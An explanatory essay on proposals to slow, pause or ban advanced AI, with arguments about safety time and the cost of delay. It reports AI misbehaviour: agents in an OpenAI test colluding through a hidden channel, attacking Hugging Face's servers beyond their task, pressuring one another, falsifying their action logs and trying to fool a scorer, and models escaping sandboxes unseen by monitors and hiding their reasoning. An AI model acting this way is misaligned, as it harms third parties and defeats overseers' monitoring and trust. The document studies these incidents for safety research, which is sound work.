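# Arguments for slowing the race to advanced AI, and the comparisons with the atom bomb and the printing press

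## What slowing, pausing and banning mean, and who has called for them

Slowing AI development means deliberately reducing the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve, without stopping their improvement. Scientists and campaigners have argued for some form of restraint since 2023. The heads of leading AI companies joined them in the summer and fall of 2026, as AI took on a growing share of the research that improves it. Many of these advocates regard AI that can match people in every area as a turning point that would change the course of history in ways that are hard to reverse. They often compare it with the atom bomb or the printing press.

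There are several proposals for slowing AI development, though people on both sides of the debate tend to speak as if there were only one. The proposals would stop different people from doing different things. Someone can support one proposal and think another disastrous, as the chief executive of Anthropic does.

### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Definitions vary, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could arguably meet that definition and still fail at things any adult can do. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have outplayed every grandmaster for years, but they are not superintelligent because they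 can only play chess.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable models in existence at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. The definition includes unreleased models because companies use their newest models internally before release, and some of the proposals below target that use. Developers train a model by running a long computation that adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run models.

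*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its more capable successors. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, divides this process into three stages. First, people design the experiments and write the code with AI's help. Next, AI does most of that work while people supervise. Finally, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor without human involvement. Parekh thinks the industry has reached the second stage. He uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the third, which others call *full* recursive self-improvement.

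### Four different proposals

| Proposal | What stops | For whom | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing (or pacing) | Nothing outright; capabilities rise at a lower rate | Ideally every frontier developer | As long as safety work lags behind | Safety methods catching up |
| Pause | Development of more capable models; existing ones stay in use | Every developer that agrees, or that a government compels | A limited period | Usually a date |
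| Ban | A whole kind of AI, such as superintelligence | Everyone under the law or treaty | Open-ended | Repeal, or proof that stated conditions hold |
| Conditional halt | Work beyond a stated danger point | Whichever developer reaches it | Unknown in advance | Evidence of adequate safeguards |

A ban with exit conditions differs from a conditional halt in its default, though the two can look similar on paper. Under a ban, the work is illegal until somebody shows that it can be done safely. Under a conditional halt, developers carry on until they reach the danger point, so somebody has to define that point in advance and notice when a developer reaches it. A fixed-term pause requires neither kind of proof, because it ends on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned.

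Real appeals mix these forms, and a few of them carry a label that does not fit.

### Calls for a pause or a ban

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the best-known call for a pause in March 2023. Its open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Labs could keep running and selling their existing models. Leading researchers signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the heads of the AI companies, except Elon Musk, did not, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* The labs did not adopt the pause. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has since come to support slowing, but he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea of a pause "made little sense back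 then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

In October 2025 the institute released a new statement, which called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement set no end date for the ban. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI...*, suggests an unusual coalition of signatories. By November 2025 the AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 of them.

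Read literally, the 2025 statement is narrower than the 2023 letter. It would let companies train better chatbots, as long as they fell short of superintelligence. The ban would also last much longer than the letter's pause, perhaps forever, since the public might never consent. Developers may not know before training a model whether it will be superintelligent, a problem the statement leaves to lawmakers.

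Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took up that problem in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason described these terms in November 2026 under the headline *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, which is a fair statement of the trade-off. Banning precursors lets a regulator act before superintelligence exists, but the earlier the precursors, the more likely the ban is to cover products already on sale. Congress has not passed the bill. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.

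### Calls to slow down

The most detailed plan for slowing is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group had drawn wide attention in 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence has dire outcomes. It calls the new scenario "Plan A" because the scenario describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments strike a deal in 2029, hold AI at about the level of top human experts for the first half of the 2030s, then stop development altogether until 2040 while researchers work on alignment. The governments then let development resume, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

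Journalists have described the plan in different ways because it has both a capped phase and a stopped phase. Semafor wrote of a temporary pause in frontier research, while Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted the six authors' phrase, a "verified slowdown", in which each side can check that the other is complying. The authors also want AI companies to open everything except the weights to outside scrutiny. Even under such a slowdown, the economy might still double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

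Even people who like the plan disagree about what to slow. AI improves through more compute and through *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement understood the plan to let compute grow while holding back algorithmic progress. One preferred the reverse, with tight limits on compute and none on research, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The scenario also contains a much longer delay called "Plan S", which a co-author conceded in the same discussion "might even be better than Plan A".

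Less than three weeks later, on July 28, 2026, employees of the AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They write that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities might then grow beyond human understanding and control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter's website at one point listed 1,171 names, and Deseret News later reported 1,376. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment.

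The letter's signatories want the ability to slow AI development, and they take no position on whether to use it now. Commentators misdescribe this appeal more often than any other. An opinion piece in Deseret News, for example, summarized it as a demand to slow AI down until people can make sure of controlling it. Fortune (2026) correctly described the request as one for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says this restraint is why so many people could sign. The comments he collected support his view. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether or when slowing would be necessary, and another OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping". A third, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

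Those 1,376 people are a small part of the workforce. By the evening of publication, 9.8 percent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI lab DeepMind, according to a tally that Mowshowitz reproduced, which took staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a higher rate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped with the wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the text was still "softpedaling". He argued that engineers who disagreed that badly about the safety of a bridge would close it at once.

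Amodei went further than the letter on September 12, 2026. As recently as January he had thought slowing basically impossible, because autocracies would press on if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. In the September essay Amodei argued that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models, citing the acceleration of AI research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

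1. Each frontier company admits outside evaluators who work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law gets in the way, agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, China above all.

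Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) more bluntly called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely.

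The November essay turns the September plan into an outline for American legislation, built on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh set them out:

- Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or put one to internal use, and would disclose serious incidents.
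- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Evaluators embedded in the companies would become compulsory.
- A "speed limit" would guard against full recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, for 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal, before using it to improve the next one.
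- Capability thresholds would hold back models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that individual states may exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports this position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Anthropic has begun applying a weaker version to itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research can go ahead. It has delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and it has suspended the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

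Amodei rejects a stop to the development of more capable AI, which is what the 2023 letter asked for, yet he has ordered three pauses at Anthropic. These positions are mostly consistent, because each of Anthropic's measures interrupts one step at one company while the rest of the work continues. Many such interruptions add up to slower progress. The distinction is not sharp, however. If the government used the power he would give it to block training runs, and used it against every company at once, the result would effectively be a pause.

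### Halts that depend on conditions

On the same day, November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a conditional proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It opens with a commitment to keep building smarter AI, then argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

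The proposal is unfinished as a conditional halt. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first threshold lies, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Their only guide to placing the threshold is whether people can still monitor what the models do. Downes (2026), a Canadian education researcher, dismissed the proposal in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a reasonable description of the proposal as it stands, since a developer cannot yet know what would oblige it to stop. It is too harsh on the principle, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards would constrain developers if somebody enforced it.

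OpenAI has paused at least once. In September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models because an AI agent had escaped from the closed environment in which the company was training it. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it decided for itself when to resume. Legislation along Amodei's lines would take that decision away from the company, which is a larger change than setting any particular length for a pause.

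### Who opposes slowing

Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft quickly supported the September essay. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which much of frontier AI runs, dissented, and then, in Parekh's account, Washington called it a hoax. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, though a later White House accord favors embedded evaluators. Many opponents argue that whoever slows down will lose to a rival, usually China. Others stress that AI could contribute to growth and help cure disease. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, reject the premise that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Some critics fear that the institutions needed to restrain AI could become an international tyranny, and some suspect the companies of using caution as a cover for seeking profit. These objections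 still carry weight in Washington, even though the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation the new Congress enacts.

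## Why more time might make AI safer

The main argument for slowing down is about time. Researchers have to learn how to keep a powerful AI system under control before somebody builds it, and the faster development goes, the less time they have to learn. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The capabilities of frontier AI are growing faster than people's ability to understand and control it.
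2. Some of the resulting failures could not be undone.
3. People would use extra time to reduce the risk of such failures.
4. Therefore slower progress lowers the total risk.

Premise 1 compares the speed of capability work with the speed of safety work, so evidence that AI is improving quickly does not settle it. Suppose a step up in capability takes twelve months and the safety work for that step takes nine, so developers can finish the safety work before they move on. If AI then starts helping with research and the next step takes only six months, they can no longer finish in time unless AI speeds up the safety work as well. At double speed, the safety work would take four and a half months, and they could finish it in time again. By the same reasoning, a slowdown that held back both kinds of work equally would achieve nothing.

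### Whether capability is outrunning control

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 people and examined employee surveys, compute and staffing figures, and performance data on released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

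Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. A figure of 1.1 would hardly be an acceleration. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows how well it carries over to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central claim. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

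Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four showed an acceleration. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR likewise thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI's help in late 2025.

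The evidence for AI-driven acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic, though Amodei writes that it is starting to happen across the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from METR's figures that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. But he calls the extrapolation naive, and the figures come from a single company.

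The other half of premise 1 concerns control, and here the evidence is firmer. Developers commonly set one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its *chain of thought*, the text it writes as it works through a problem. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tests how well this works on new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), for which the institute interviewed 25 experts, had predicted in May that these properties would weaken.

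The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) gave the main figures from the December tests:

- *Reasoning without writing it down.* OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without showing any work that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought has nothing to read in such cases.
- *Leaving things out.* When told to keep certain content out of their written reasoning, recent models managed it better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told.
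- *Escaping unnoticed.* Researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models had managed less than 15 percent.

The 45 percent figure sounds worse than it is because it leaves out the runs in which the model refused the task, which made up 64 percent of all runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. If the model refused about as often in the weakest sandbox as overall, it escaped unnoticed in roughly one in six runs there. The monitor also caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by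 itself.

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied what makes a model better at reasoning silently and at controlling what it writes. They found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and that some standard training methods improve models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If they are right, the work that makes models more capable also weakens one of the main ways of overseeing them. Developers can look for other ways, such as reading a model's internal signals, but they have to develop those separately, which is all that premise 1 requires.

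### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Each agent had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without free access to the internet. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, investigated what the agents did instead and reported the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

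The test's designers had mistakenly made some of the tasks impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a channel where they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used the channel between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked out the hidden codes within hours, but they had read that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. One agent handed out assignments to hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but might help the group, and a few pressed others to volunteer.

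On July 11 this effort became an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where the agents looked for clues about the scorer. Roughly 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the channel for several hours, more than 90 percent joined in, although they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to harm a real company's systems until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. The scorer never checked how the agents had obtained their codes, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

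Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found small attempts in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. In every case it found, the agents wrote in their reasoning about fooling the scorer, not people. This is somewhat reassuring, but a falsified record misleads human readers just as effectively.

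The harm was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained passwords and some private data, and copied private test data into a public dataset. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or software. Agents then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

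OpenAI's slowness to notice what its agents were doing is more directly relevant to premise 1 than the damage they did. The agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and one internal team saw some of this activity late that month. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, a week after the last meaningful attack. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, agrees in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence and adds that it might be the last one we get.

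Amodei argues that a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also doesn't see the incident as one company's failure. Axios supports this view, reporting that Anthropic and Meta both said afterward that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

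METR's findings support only part of this. They show that current agents will cooperate on a large scale to do something they have acknowledged in writing is wrong, but not that the agents would have done something much worse, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question from the investigation, along with how the behavior arose in training. The test was also unusual. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for it, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel. A skeptic can reasonably say that the remedy is to repair the tests, isolate the agents properly and watch them more closely, which a company can do without slowing down. OpenAI did all three, but it also delayed its most advanced training runs because it could not make the repairs and continue at full speed.

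### Failures that nobody could undo

People usually make technology safe by learning from its failures. When a plane crashes, investigators find the cause, and later planes are safer. If all AI failures work like this, slowing down has no obvious advantage over fixing problems promptly as they arise, because developers who move faster also learn faster. The argument for more time therefore works only if at least some failures would leave no chance to try again.

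The July incident mostly followed the ordinary pattern. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, tightened its security and let outsiders study the records. But in early July, before OpenAI understood what was happening, it had rebuilt the system the agents were using to communicate, which erased their messages. By July 8 the agents had a new channel. A correction that works only until the system finds a way around it is weaker than the repair of a plane.

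The botnet that Amodei fears would be a disaster, but people could presumably clear it up eventually. Premise 2 depends on cases in which an AI system can prevent its own correction, for example by copying itself beyond its developer's reach or by gaining control of the means to shut it down. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has in mind a superintelligence that kills or disempowers everyone. By the time anyone could confirm this by observation, it would be too late to act, so the premise has to rest on reasoning about how capable systems would behave.

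In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith assumes, without arguing for it, that such outcomes are worth taking seriously. He then considers people who accept this. If they grant that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by restraining AI, and they still oppose restraint, their position for those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". This argument is effective against someone who concedes the danger but is indifferent to it. It has no force against someone who thinks the danger is negligible, and it is weaker against someone who thinks restraint would bring fatal scenarios of its own, a trade-off Carlsmith acknowledges.

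### What the extra time would be for

When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought there was no good use for the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, manipulation or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to align dangerous AI seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

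METR's own investigation is a small example of what he means. The investigators studied material of a kind that did not exist in 2023. OpenAI at first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to fill gaps in their evidence. They learned enough on each visit to revise the report substantially. After six days they had spent about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, and important questions about a single week of misbehavior remained open.

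Amodei is right about 2023 as far as experiments are concerned, but he judges everything else too quickly. Governments don't need a model that can deceive anyone to write laws, train inspectors and work out how one country could check on another. If they had spent six months on this work in 2023, the plans Amodei now wants might be further along. He himself lists public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down today.

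Carlsmith gives the fullest account of how the time might be used. He uses "capability restraint" to mean limiting how fast or how far AI's capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. He thinks the length of the restraint depends on who does that work. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so they would need a very long time if the problem is hard. AI systems could do the research much faster if the rules allow sufficiently capable models to run with enough compute.

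Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people of today's intelligence can solve the alignment problem at all, so they want to use the time to make people smarter. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop it, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. A faster approach would be to copy human brains into software, where they could run at high speed and in large numbers, but he thinks that technology is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI could speed up that work, but he expects it to remain slower than building good automated alignment researchers, because it depends on experiments in the physical world.

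He therefore favors restraint in stages. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving to each new level of capability, and researchers would study and use the models at the current level to help meet the next standard. He warns against imagining one big pause in which researchers solve alignment, after which the race resumes as before. He thinks rules that only forbid development, with no plan for approving it when it is safe, would be harder to get adopted and would waste much of the time they gained.

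Extra time matters most near the point where AI automates AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict this automation could compress many years of progress into months, though it also found significant disagreement. If that happens, researchers might have weeks rather than years to notice a problem. The models available then would also be the most informative to study and the most useful as alignment researchers, so a month of delay would allow more safety work than the same month a few years earlier. Amodei's proposed "speed limit" of 60 to 90 days applies at this point.

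It is hard to know when to slow down. In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. It reached this judgment almost four months after mid-July, with access that few outsiders get. A developer that saves all its delay for the last moment may therefore act too late. Carlsmith proposes developing the ability to slow down early, so that governments and companies can use it when the evidence calls for it. The employees' letter of July requested this too.

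Premise 3 is that people *would* use the time well, and so far there is little evidence of this. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and accelerated its alignment training after the July incident, but it took an attack on another company to prompt these changes. A company could spend a 90-day wait planning its next model, and competition would push it to do so. This is partly why Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside the companies, where they could confirm that developers had spent the time on alignment and safeguards.

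### Whether slowing capability also slows safety

Amodei's remark about bacteria could also be used to argue against slowing down. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, the models of 2026 may be too weak for researchers to learn much about superintelligence, and they may have to build better models to learn more. Better models might also be better at alignment research. In that case, slowing capability progress would also slow safety progress, and the ratio between the two would stay as bad as before.

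One reply is that pacing leaves existing models in place, and researchers can study them for as long as they like after training ends. At present, researchers lack time with each model before its successor makes it obsolete. A developer can also slow capability and safety research by different amounts. Anthropic's 14-day rule does this on a small scale by holding back only capability research. A company that cuts back its capability research can also move people and computing power to safety.

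These replies depend on distinguishing safety research from capability research, which is often impossible. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Carlsmith reports that some people are so afraid alignment research will produce capability breakthroughs that they would not spend any of the time gained by slowing down on it. He disagrees, mainly because he doubts that any restraint could hold for decades, and researchers will need to have learned something by the time it fails.

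AI can already do some safety work, as the investigation of the July incident showed. METR's three-person team had six days on OpenAI's premises to analyze about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents sorted messages by subject and searched the transcripts for falsified records. The team could hardly have done this in six days without them. Such help weakens the case for a long halt, because safety work that AI can speed up needs less calendar time.

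However, the investigators describe these assistants as often unreliable and found that they had missed some of the falsified records. People had also told the assistants what to look for. Aligning a more capable system would mean finding failures that nobody has thought of yet, perhaps in a model that can hide them. According to ifeng, AISI's December tests found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

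If Pachocki and colleagues are right, such assistants will also become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. An automated alignment researcher that cheats on its own tests, as the agents in July tried to do, would be worse than a slow human one because it would quickly produce false reassurance. Checking these automated researchers is one of the more urgent uses of any time gained, and people can start with the models they already have.

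### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if the first three premises are true, slower progress lowers total risk only if waiting removes more danger than it adds. Delay postpones the good that AI could do, may give a less careful rival the lead, and may let unused computing power build up, allowing a sudden jump in AI capabilities later.

Carlsmith accepts this condition and concludes that the case for another year of delay depends on how far the risk would fall during that year, not on the level of risk alone. If the chance of catastrophe were 50 percent and research had stalled, waiting would gain nothing unless it got research moving again. If the chance were 5 percent and falling quickly, waiting could be well worthwhile. He therefore criticizes advocates who would lift restraint only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. The 2025 statement against superintelligence,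 which demands broad scientific consensus, is open to this criticism because researchers could reduce the risk to a low level long before they all agreed that they had.

He expects the risk to fall fastest at the beginning, while researchers are still doing the easiest work, so he considers the first few years of restraint the most valuable. On that view, the argument from time supports a slowdown of some years, with a review at each stage, much better than it supports an open-ended ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree, because they do not think there is much easy work to be done at the present level of human intelligence. If they are right, a few years would reduce the risk very little.

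## What delay costs, and when it is worth paying

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from this figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If advanced AI would have cured some of these people, slowing it down means they die, even though nobody could identify which of them would have lived.

### The case against waiting

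In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z backs AI companies, calls developing AI "a moral obligation". He argues that human intelligence produced nearly everything that has made life better, and that AI would greatly add to that intelligence. He expects new medicines, ways to deal with climate change, and possibly the greatest economic boom in history. On this view, a government that slows AI keeps these benefits from people who need them.

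Amodei agrees about the benefits and has personal reasons to want them soon. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If his forecast is right, each year of delay means more patients will die shortly before a cure arrives, as his father did.

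AI might also reduce other dangers. Andreessen wants to use it to defend against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars. If the world waits, it faces these threats without such help for longer. Bostrom therefore rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, since a person who declines to play roulette is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but might die of the disease first.

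The argument is strong because the deaths from waiting are happening now, whereas the catastrophe may never come. Andreessen goes further and gives almost no weight to the risk of catastrophe. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error", because software is not alive and does not want anything. But OpenAI's agents, which are not alive, attacked Hugging Face in July, and whether they "wanted" to made no difference to the company. If there is any risk of catastrophe, the obligation to build AI quickly depends on how large that risk is and how fast it would fall with time.

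### A break-even calculation

The simplest way to compare the two sides is to count lives. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75 percent of a world population of a little over 8 billion. We make the assumption most favorable to speed, that successful AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrives. We also assume that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and we count only people alive today.

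Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if developers launch the AI now. On average, 90 percent of people survive. If developers wait a year, 0.75 percent of people die before the launch, so waiting saves more people only if 0.9925 × (1 − new risk) is greater than 0.90. The risk would have to fall below 9.32 percent, a cut of 0.68 percentage points. In general, if *p* is the risk today and *d* is the share of people who die in a year, the risk has to fall by more than (1 − *p*) × *d* / (1 − *d*) during that year.

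| Risk if launched today | Cut needed from a one-year delay | Cut as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | under 1% |

If the risk is below about 0.75 percent, a year's delay does more harm than good even if it removes the risk completely. By this arithmetic, someone as confident as Andreessen that AI will not kill people is right to oppose any delay. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should accept a year's delay if it removes at least about a fifteenth of that risk. To be worthwhile, the two years that Amodei would like to gain would have to bring a 10 percent risk below 8.6 percent. If a single 90-day wait under his proposed "speed limit" made every cure 90 days late, it would have to cut that risk by about 0.17 percentage points.

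These thresholds are high because the assumption about cures is so generous. New drugs have to go through clinical trials, as Bostrom points out, and then reach patients. Delaying AI by a year would still postpone a cure by a year, even if the cure would have taken five years to reach patients anyway. The delay would cause fewer deaths if AI would prevent only some deaths, or if existing models would find some of the cures without it. If a year's delay caused a quarter as many deaths, the cut needed at 10 percent risk would fall from 0.68 points to 0.17.

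Counting lives rather than years of life also favors speed, unless AI can reverse aging. Curing an 85-year-old of cancer might add a few years of life, while a catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person.

### Bostrom on how long to wait

Bostrom assumes that AI *can* reverse aging and measures outcomes in years of life, again counting only people who already exist. He assumes that the average person has another 40 years to live without superintelligence, and that with it everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once is then better than never launching it if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

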